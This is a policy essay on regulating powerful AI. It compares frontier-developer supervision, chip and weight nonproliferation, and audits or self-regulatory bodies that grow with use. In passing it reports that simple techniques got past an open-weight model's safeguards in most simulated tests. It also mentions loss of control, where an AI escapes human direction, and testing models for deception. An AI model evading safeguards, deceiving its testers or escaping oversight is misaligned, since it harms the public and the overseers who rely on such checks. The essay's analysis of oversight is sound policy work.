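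This approach settles whom to regulate but not how strictly. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open options from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants, and say they may disagree with each other about the details.

The choice of threshold can change which developers are supervised. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). A spending threshold would catch a laboratory that has billions from investors but nothing yet to sell, which this revenue threshold would miss. ARI's blueprint would cover only developers that have carried out a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. A company with $300 million to spend, little revenue and an unusually efficient training method could fall below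 all three thresholds, however dangerous its model was. ARI would have the regulator adjust the computing threshold and eventually define frontier models by what they can do, which brings back the problem of measuring capabilities.

New York has also made its Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising banks, responsible for its law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department will have broad powers to make and enforce rules under the amended act, which takes effect in January 2027.

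### Harm that arises with users

A team that watches the developer may never hear about harm in a hospital or a bank. A draft federal law that circulated in June 2026 focused on the developers of powerful models and left most businesses that deploy them outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

Supporters of supervision mostly reply that other bodies should deal with such harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based regulation to be the only kind, and point out that many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. Wills would keep supervisors focused on the most serious risks, since a wider remit could distract them. Bennett agrees, but admits that arranging for other regulators to handle everything else is "easier said than done".

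This division of labour is fair when a hospital enters the wrong patient's weight into a system that calculates drug doses. It works less well when the model itself makes a mistake that shows up only in certain hospitals. The developer sees the requests but not the patients, and each hospital sees only its own patients, so it doesn't see the same mistake elsewhere. The supervisor would need an arrangement with the health regulator to combine the developer's information with the hospitals', and similar arrangements for every other field in which a hidden fault could do serious harm.

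Wider use of AI systems therefore gives supervisors more outside bodies to work with but adds few companies that they must supervise.

### When there are no longer only a few

A rise in the number of companies with powerful AI would be a much bigger problem for this view. Bennett acknowledges that AI capabilities have tended to become cheaper to reproduce. If that continues, he says, full supervision of every company may become impractical, and a tiered system might be better. He does not design one, but supervisors might, for example, keep a permanent team at each of the five leading developers, examine the next 30 once a year, and require only incident reports from the rest.

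Tiered supervision makes sense only if the companies in the lower tiers are less dangerous. A rule that applies to the five leading developers will always cover five, no matter how many others can do serious harm. If the fortieth-best model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer should face more than paperwork requirements.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take this possibility seriously, but argue the leading companies would still need special attention because some risks will appear there first or in their most severe form. Supervising those companies would then be necessary but no longer sufficient. For dangerous systems behind the frontier, they admit they have no very good answer. A second regime might work if a manageable number of companies made such systems, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. They worry that strict limits on who may possess or use powerful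 models would threaten personal liberty. They are more confident about investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure.

ARI offers a partial solution for overseeing a growing number of companies. It thinks the government can maintain enough expertise but probably cannot do all the examinations as developers, altered models and AI agents multiply. Accredited private firms could take over some of the work once enough good ones exist. At first the government would do every examination itself. Later, each developer would also choose a private examiner for each type of risk, and eventually the government would assign a second private examiner instead of doing most examinations itself. It would still do some, and it alone would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate.

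Private examiners can help supervise a hundred companies, but not a hundred thousand people who have downloaded a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, there is no company for a supervisor to work inside. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, also favoured rules for a handful of well-resourced developers, but said regulators might have to shift their focus to how people use AI if smaller, possibly open, models came to dominate. Even then, a supervisor could examine a powerful open-weight model before its developer published it.

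## The case for keeping powerful models in few hands, and how fast they spread

Close supervision can work for five companies, but not for a hundred thousand people who have downloaded a model. Advocates of nonproliferation conclude that if oversight cannot keep up with the number of people and companies that have powerful models, governments must limit that number. They take the idea from nuclear policy, where a handful of states have mostly kept nuclear weapons to themselves because making them requires rare material and very large plants. Whether the same approach can work for AI depends on how quickly powerful models get cheaper and who gives them away.

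### What an enforcing body would have to do

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to prevent terrorists and small pariah states from getting AI that could help someone make a bioweapon or shut down a power grid. They would control chips, model weights and the use of models to keep such AI from terrorists. They do not expect to keep it from China, and would handle rivalry between great powers separately, through mutual threats of sabotage.

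One proposal is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, though firms with a good record might earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were at their recorded locations, with help from tamper-evident cameras, and satellite images would reveal undeclared sites. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and switch itself off in the wrong country. The estimate would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but perhaps not Malaysia from Singapore. Smuggling seems to be a real problem. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

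The enforcing body would therefore look like a customs service, with a register of every high-end chip, field staff, and agreements with the countries where chips end up.

Guarding model weights is a different task because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Hendrycks and colleagues want security that would stop a well-funded terrorist group, or an employee who believes that everyone should have the model. Under their proposal, governments would require companies to undergo simulated break-ins and would help them share intelligence about threats. They think that stopping the best state spies would take years and do more harm than good. At most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send much of that talent abroad.

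One proposal for controlling the use of models compares AI companies to firms that make DNA to order and screen orders for known pathogens. An AI company would check who its customers are and refuse dangerous requests, and an overseer would have to test whether the refusals hold up. This control works only for hosted models.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group, starts from the fear that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, whoever builds it. It proposes a national regulator with three licences:

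| Licence | Who needs it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning to use more than 10²⁵ operations | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ operations a second | Tracking hardware and checking customers' identities |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Continued compliance with safety rules, with automatic approval if capabilities do not rise significantly |

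The compute threshold is low. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, and a data centre of that size would need over three years at full speed to carry out 10²⁵ operations. The low threshold allows for developers who link several sites together, but it also covers many data centres that could not train a frontier model on their own. The regulator could revoke licences, delete AI systems, prosecute developers and order a shutdown. It would also enforce bans on some kinds of AI, including systems that surpass humans at general tasks and systems that improve other AIs. These bans would apply to models of any size, so the regulator would need staff who could test for these abilities in models that nobody had submitted for a licence.

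Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in *Global Policy* in 2019, leads to much more demanding enforcement. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. "By default" means in a world like ours, where the police cannot prevent every crime, no authority can make all countries cooperate, and at least a few people want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom argues that surviving such a technology may require policing that stops nearly every attempt to misuse it, and global governance that stops any country from opting out. He imagines everyone wearing a device that streams video and sound to software, which alerts officers to anything suspicious. He offers this to illustrate what safety might require, not as something to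 build today. Such a system would oversee nearly everyone, far more than the few thousand buyers, at most, covered by chip licences.

### Cheaper training

A chip register is most useful if dangerous models stay expensive to train. But training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, because a dollar buys more computing power and better algorithms need less of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of software that recognises images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

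They distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which helps those with the biggest budgets too. Suppose that training becomes four times cheaper each year, a plausible rate for language models, and that a model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today:

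| | Today | After 3.3 years | After 6.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a model with the capability | $1 billion | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Training that $1 billion buys, at today's prices | $1 billion | $100 billion | $10 trillion |

The first row shows the access effect. A company with $10 million gets the capability after 3.3 years, and a research group with $100,000 gets it after 6.6. The second row shows the performance effect. By the time the company with $10 million has caught up with today's best model, the developer with $1 billion can train one with a hundred times as much effective computing power. The developer with $1 billion will therefore usually be the first to encounter new dangers, while the old ones keep spreading to groups with less money.

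This calculation assumes that budgets stay the same, that every developer benefits equally from new algorithms and hardware, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leading developers have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their discoveries secret, which lengthens their lead. But if a developer publishes its weights or has them stolen, the research group does not have to wait 6.6 years.

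The lead also matters less on tasks where performance can't improve much further. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer makes it noticeably better. If some kinds of attack have a similar limit, the defenders' better models may not help them much. Some dangerous tools may also need little computing power from the start. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, and they worry that similar tools could help with bioweapons. A regulator watching for huge training runs would miss a model trained with so little computation.

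The access effect also appears in general-purpose models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, little more than a quarter as many. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, while Kimi K2.5 scores 148, two points below GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Training Kimi K2.5 took too few operations to have required a licence under the threshold that ControlAI proposes.

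### Will small budgets catch up completely?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if they keep outspending everyone else. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and use a formula that other researchers fitted to real training runs:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

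C is the number of operations used in training, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of computing removes. The comparison is between a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 and a leader who starts at $1,000 and raises spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year.

With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 in a little over three years and then narrows. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader spends about $340 million on a model. After 15 years it is about 0.03, and the leader spends nearly $200 billion. By then its loss is close to the floor of 1.7, so the leader has little left to gain, while the meek developer is still improving.

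The mathematics is fine, but loss is a poor measure of danger. A tiny improvement in predicting text can mean that a model has learned the rules of arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and they are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and can do more than imitate people. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that small differences can decide a contest between opponents, such as a race. An attack on a defended computer network is also such a contest. In an extension of their mathematical model, the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row, as most serious attacks would.

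Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models that are cheap to run have come much closer to the best ones on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared small models with large ones, using size as a rough substitute for training budget, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. It is therefore reasonable to expect older capabilities to become cheap, but much less safe to assume that someone with $1,000 can keep up with the best models.

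### The falling price of running a model

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science with a new OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can charge extra for a short time before competitors arrive. They caution that the numbers are not exact, since benchmarks only roughly represent the work people pay for.

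This fall in price is better evidence of wider access than of more holders, because OpenAI still holds the weights however cheaply it sells access. The 13-fold figure is therefore not a substitute for the fourfold one in the table above. Lower running costs do make a stolen or downloaded model more useful to whoever has it, at least where the savings come from better chips and smaller models and not just from thinner profit margins.

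### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most new holders of a powerful model download it rather than train it, so the number of holders depends heavily on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The June issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

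*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and measures a model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among older models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. These lags again do not look like a clear trend.

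The lag may be longer for dangerous skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since, with Kimi K3.1 Pro matching a Claude model from June on three simulated networks. The lag varies somewhat with the test used. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, finds a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

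This evidence suggests that models anyone can download trail the best released models by roughly three to seven months. The delay since a capability first existed is longer if companies have stronger models they have not released.

Anthropic's experience shows what one company can achieve by restricting access to a model. In spring 2026, it released Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, also had strong cyber abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the report's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making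 open-weight rivals look reckless, but Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cyber tasks.

A law that binds only American companies would not have stopped GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Judging by Raschka's figures, a ban on American releases would have left the overall lag unchanged, because the leading open-weight model is Chinese.

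Many more people can also download a model than can run it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 14 H100 chips, which a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford but a teenager with a gaming computer could not. Smaller models fit on a laptop but are further behind the frontier.

### Distillation and rented chips

Two ways around the controls require neither theft nor smuggling. One is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues include it among the techniques that let smaller models perform like larger ones. Security around the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because it needs only the answers, which a hosted model's provider sells. A provider can look for accounts that send enormous numbers of varied questions, but many honest business customers do that too.

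Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation contributes to the short lag. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data, so they cannot check directly how much of it came from other companies' models. Better monitoring of accounts could lengthen the lag if most of the data came from those models, because the followers would then depend on the leaders. If very little did, such monitoring would annoy customers and have almost no effect on the lag.

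A developer that cannot buy advanced chips can also rent them over the internet in somebody else's data centre. Because the chips stay in an approved country, a location check finds nothing wrong. A US rule on remote chip access addresses this gap, but it dates only from November 2026, too recently to tell whether it has affected the lag. To enforce any such rule, officials have to find out who is really behind a customer account, not just track shipments. ControlAI's proposed compute licence would make data centres do the first round of checks. Pilz and colleagues likewise suggest that cloud providers verify their customers, watch for suspicious activity and prepare to shut down harmful models quickly.

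### Restricting the frontier or restricting a capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that AI may soon help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but she objects that Hendrycks and colleagues have chosen a goal that keeps getting harder to achieve. A policy can target the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any given time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Few developers can reach the frontier because doing so keeps getting more expensive. But a terrorist needs only the fixed capability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach.

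She asks the reader to imagine that nuclear technology had developed in the same way, so that a bomb needed less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, governments could keep track of large uranium stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more invasive and less effective every year. Real bombs did not become easier to make in this way, so comparing chips to uranium makes nonproliferation look more workable for AI than it is.

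The same thing would happen to a licensing threshold. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and that algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume. In five years, the same capability would take about 6 × 10²³ operations. To keep controlling it, a regulator would have to lower the threshold about 170-fold and license everyone above it. If hardware also got cheaper, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $110,000, which would make Bostrom's problem of watching everybody plausible.

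### What nonproliferation can still do

Toner's argument is convincing against a permanent ban on a fixed capability but much weaker against a temporary one, and she agrees that delay is valuable. She favours keeping new models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, because this extends what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare. The 10,000 vulnerabilities that defenders found with Claude Mythos Preview are some evidence that people use this time. Toner also suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation, if pressed, would say they want only a delay of a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, seem to want lasting restrictions, so they do disagree with her on this point.

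Export controls also look more useful when they target frontier developers. Toner says they are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but a frontier developer may need hundreds of thousands. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Pilz and colleagues think a small number of cloud providers probably own much of the world's AI computing power. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. An overseer could learn a lot from a few such hosts, though not about attackers who run private copies.

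Supporters of nonproliferation can also point out that cheap training is not yet the main reason powerful models spread. The leading open-weight models come from companies that can afford large training runs and choose to publish the weights. For now, an agreement to withhold the most dangerous weights would have to bind perhaps ten firms, most of them in China and the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could come to see such an agreement as in its own interest, as the Soviet Union did with limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That may be optimistic while open weights are such a good way for Chinese companies to win users abroad. An agreement would still be far easier than policing everyone who can spend $110,000 on training, though it will get harder each year that governments delay.

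Toner limits her argument to misuse and excludes loss of control, in which an AI system itself escapes human direction, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. If the danger comes from the most capable systems, restricting the frontier is the right kind of policy. However, Pilz and colleagues point out that even if a careful company recognised that a model was uncontrollable and refused to deploy it, the ability to build such a model would still spread. The risk would at first come from frontier developers, but a few years later others could build models with the same capabilities. Researchers could use those years to work out how to control such models, but every later developer would also have to use their solution.

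### What would show whether holders will stay few

The most useful number would be the cost, measured every year, of training a model that passes a fixed test of dangerous ability, such as breaking into a particular simulated network. If that cost falls fourfold a year, a chip register can delay the spread of such models by a few years at best. The cost may fall more slowly if reinforcement learning makes the later stages of training much more expensive to copy, and the nuclear comparison would then seem more apt than it does now.

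Estimates of the open-weight lag would be more informative if they started on the day a capability first appeared inside a company. Only the developers know that date, so an overseer would have to require them to report it. It would also help to measure how long it takes before the same capability runs on a single ordinary computer. Toner says a capability often moves from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip in only a couple of years, which is still longer than the three to seven months before the first open-weight release.

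Somebody should also count the companies that publish weights within, say, six months of the frontier, and measure how the lag between the frontier and the best published weights changes when one of them stops publishing. If the lag grew from four months to a year, that would mean a few companies' decisions still control how fast powerful models spread. If it barely changed, other developers would already be close enough behind to replace the company that stopped.

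## The case for oversight that grows with use

Supporters of a third view think much of the harm from AI arises where people use it. For example, a nurse may accept a wrong dose because the hospital's software is usually right, and an official who watches only the leading AI developers will not see it happen. On this view, every new hospital, bank or school that relies on a system gives overseers more to do, even if the number of developers stays the same.

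Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules written for separate models or systems will probably miss risks that appear only when agents work in real settings. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that developers train AI on data from websites and data brokers, and that people reach it through search engines, browsers and app stores. It argues that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but will not address the problems of these connected markets.

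The number of users is only a rough guide to how much oversight a system needs. If another million people ask a chatbot for recipes, the overseer has little new to learn, and the provider can still fix a fault for everyone at once. But when the first clinic lets the same model prescribe drugs, the model can fail in new ways and the overseer has new people to question. An overseer's staff therefore has to grow mainly with the number of settings where a failure would be serious. More users in the same setting mostly mean the overseer has to act faster.

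Governments could handle this growing workload by expanding public agencies, delegating work to private bodies, or using software. Most proposals combine the three.

### Public agencies

The European Union divides enforcement of its AI Act between national authorities and a central office. National market surveillance authorities, which already check that products meet safety rules, enforce the duties for high-risk systems. These are used in certain regulated products or in one of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties of companies that make general-purpose models.

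The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment, moved this boundary in 2026. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for an AI system if the company that made it, or another in the same corporate group, also made the general-purpose model it is built on, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office also oversees AI in very large online platforms and search engines, which EU law defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The new powers date from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

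The Gemini app, which Google builds on its own model, therefore falls to the AI Office. If a small firm builds a hiring tool on the same model, a national authority oversees the tool and the AI Office oversees the model. This division is sensible because Google can correct its app for the whole EU at once, so 27 national authorities would gain little by pursuing the company separately. Hiring tools are more numerous and varied, and a national authority is closer to the employers who use them.

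Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Office still needs national authorities for coercive measures on their territory, such as entering a building by force. Its sole responsibility also has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, financial institutions, law enforcement, border management and the courts.

Some of these exceptions reflect the case for relying on existing regulators. A bank supervisor knows which banks have lent carelessly before, can demand their records and hears their customers' complaints. Teaching its staff about AI may well be quicker than teaching an AI agency about banking. But every such regulator needs its own AI experts, and each sees only its own sector. If one model gave bad advice to both loan officers and pharmacists, the bank supervisor and the medicines regulator might each notice a few odd cases, and someone would have to compare them to find the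 common cause.

The EU's arrangement also depends on companies classifying their own systems correctly, which is hard even for experts. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's employees counts as vocational education, which would make it high-risk.

The rules are lightest for the organisations closest to the harm. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and must tell the hospital or employer using it which measures to take, but the hospital has no clear duty to take all of them. It must assign competent people to watch the system and suspend it if certain risks arise, but Gardhouse and colleagues think this falls short of requiring the oversight that the provider designed. A supporter of the third view should probably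 want stronger duties for organisations that use these systems before hiring more inspectors, because an inspector can do little about a hospital that has met its obligations. The high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, so it is too early to judge how well national authorities will enforce them.

The United States has no equivalent federal structure. Ramzanali and Lenhart compare its position to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that make every later change harder. In their example, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The department was using a law written to control exports to regulate a domestic company's product. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert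 agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, protect data and prepare for future technologies.

Such an agency could follow a problem from the training data to the app store without help from other agencies. But it might also assign its best people to competition cases and leave a dangerous model unexamined. Much the same worry leads Wills to keep frontier supervisors focused on the worst risks. Separate divisions with protected budgets could reduce this danger. The agency would still need sector regulators, since nobody proposes that it develop its own expertise in areas such as hospital inspection.

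Washington currently has a 120-day task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to 杨 in *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*. At its first meeting, on 16 October, it set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and enforcement and responsibility. A permanent agency would handle much the same subjects, but 120 days is too short to do more than recommend a system of oversight.

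### Private overseers

*Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes the most ambitious form of delegation. Governments would set the outcomes regulation should achieve and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. As more companies needed oversight, more regulators could enter the market, and the government would have to watch only the regulators.

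In a regulatory market, AI companies might choose whichever regulator was least strict. The government could take away a lax regulator's licence, but only if it could tell that the regulator was failing. Failure is easier to detect when officials can count the outcomes, such as crashes per million miles driven by autonomous cars, than when they must judge the chance of a rare catastrophe. Regulatory markets may therefore suit common uses of AI better than the most dangerous models.

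Illinois has adopted something much simpler, a new law that makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois is the first US state to require this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California followed in September with SB 813, under which the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, though no company has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

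In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, instead proposes a national body that would test the most capable models before release. Developers would cooperate voluntarily at first, and testing would later become a condition of entering the American market.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let in outside assessors without waiting for a law to require it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

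| | Illinois auditors | California's verification organizations | Hassabis's standards body | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The developer | The state designates them; companies choose whether to hire one | The US would establish the body | The developer, by agreement |
| Who pays? | The developer | The company assessed may pay market rates | Mostly the industry | – |
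| What can they see? | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Whatever the company agrees to show | Models, up to 30 days before release | Employee-like access at Anthropic; an agreed scope at OpenAI |
| Who publishes the findings? | The developer, with redactions | No duty to publish an assessment | Not specified | The assessors, subject to some redactions |
| Who can punish the developer? | The state's Attorney General | Nobody, under this law | The body could keep a model off the US market once its tests became mandatory | Nobody |

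Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed before final passage, the developer pays its auditor. The two cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. However, the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The developer can also make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and restrict copying or note-taking, which protects trade secrets but makes the auditor's conclusions harder for anyone else to check.

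The audit checks only compliance with the act, which largely means whether a developer followed its own safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the purpose as confirming that companies follow their own standards. A developer that ran the two weak tests it promised could therefore pass, while one that ran nine of ten good tests might have to explain the missing one. Publication should discourage weak commitments a little, because customers and journalists can compare what each company has promised.

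The fines are also small. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that saved $10 million by skipping a safety test would still save money after paying either fine, though the fear of bad publicity might deter it.

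The Illinois system also doesn't grow much with use. It adds an audit when another developer becomes large enough, but not when a developer's model spreads to another thousand hospitals. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. If a faulty chatbot seriously harmed 7,500 people in separate conversations over a month, the total would far exceed this threshold, but no single incident would reach it.

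California's SB 813 could reach many more uses, because it covers AI systems in general and not just the largest models. A hospital, for example, could hire a verification organization to assess its dosing software. The state can check these organizations by suspending or removing any that misrepresent their work or have a serious conflict of interest. But the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary, so the companies that most need assessment can decline it.

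Companies have some incentives to take part. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Customers or insurers might also insist on an assessment. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive, so a hospital that wants an auditor will know where to look. Demand may still be strongest among careful companies that expect a good result.

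Embedded assessors probably have the best view of the four, because they can ask an engineer a question over lunch instead of waiting for an annual audit. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Neither arrangement lets the assessors order a change, and both exist because the companies agreed to them. Embedded assessors are better suited to finding a problem inside a developer than to noticing harm in a hospital that uses its model.

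### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis takes his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body funded by the industry to make and enforce rules for its members. According to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, such bodies work in finance and elsewhere because membership is mandatory, the rules have the force of law, and a public agency can direct or veto what the body does. Members can also appeal decisions to that agency and then to a federal court.

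The public agency for FINRA is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Another Lawfare article notes that the SEC has governed financial markets through self-regulatory bodies since 1934. The article argues that AI needs a body able to act before release, because some of the harms AI companies warn of would be irreversible and a court case would come too late.

Under Hassabis's plan, the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks, whether they were open or closed, American or foreign. It would test them for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs of deception, with help from federal agencies and the US National Labs. At first it would write the tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that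 developers could not train their models to pass. It could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

Three days after Hassabis published the plan on 14 July, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a similar proposal, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount. Fortune (2026) reports that the SEC would oversee the new body because it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. An executive order to create such a body was drafted but then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

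Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that FINRA is a poor model even for finance. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote its view that there is little evidence FINRA has policed brokers adequately, even though the SEC oversees it. Better Markets expects a similar body for AI, without an agency like the SEC overseeing it, to be weaker still. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, is less hostile. He thinks self-regulation can play a small part in a wider system of public rules.

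Ramzanali and Lenhart add a legal point that is harder to answer. FINRA enforces its own rules and securities laws that Congress passed over nearly a century, and federal courts have tied its legitimacy to SEC supervision. Congress has passed no comparable body of law on frontier AI. Putting an AI standards body under the SEC would give it a supervisor, but the SEC's experience is in financial markets, and its statutes offer little guidance on what makes a model safe.

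Supporters of delegation reply that a public agency with excellent laws but no experts would also be of little use. Hassabis wants a private body with substantial funding, mostly from industry, because it would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. It could presumably offer salaries that a government department could not. This is a good reason to let a private body design and run tests, but a weaker reason to let it decide what happens when a model fails, because that decision requires authority more than rare technical skill.

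Industry money can also fund public regulators. The Illinois bill makes large developers pay their share of the state's cost of administering the law. A federal agency could use similar fees to hire its own experts, if Congress also let it offer high enough salaries. Delegating oversight to a private body looks most attractive where governments cannot or will not change their pay and hiring rules.

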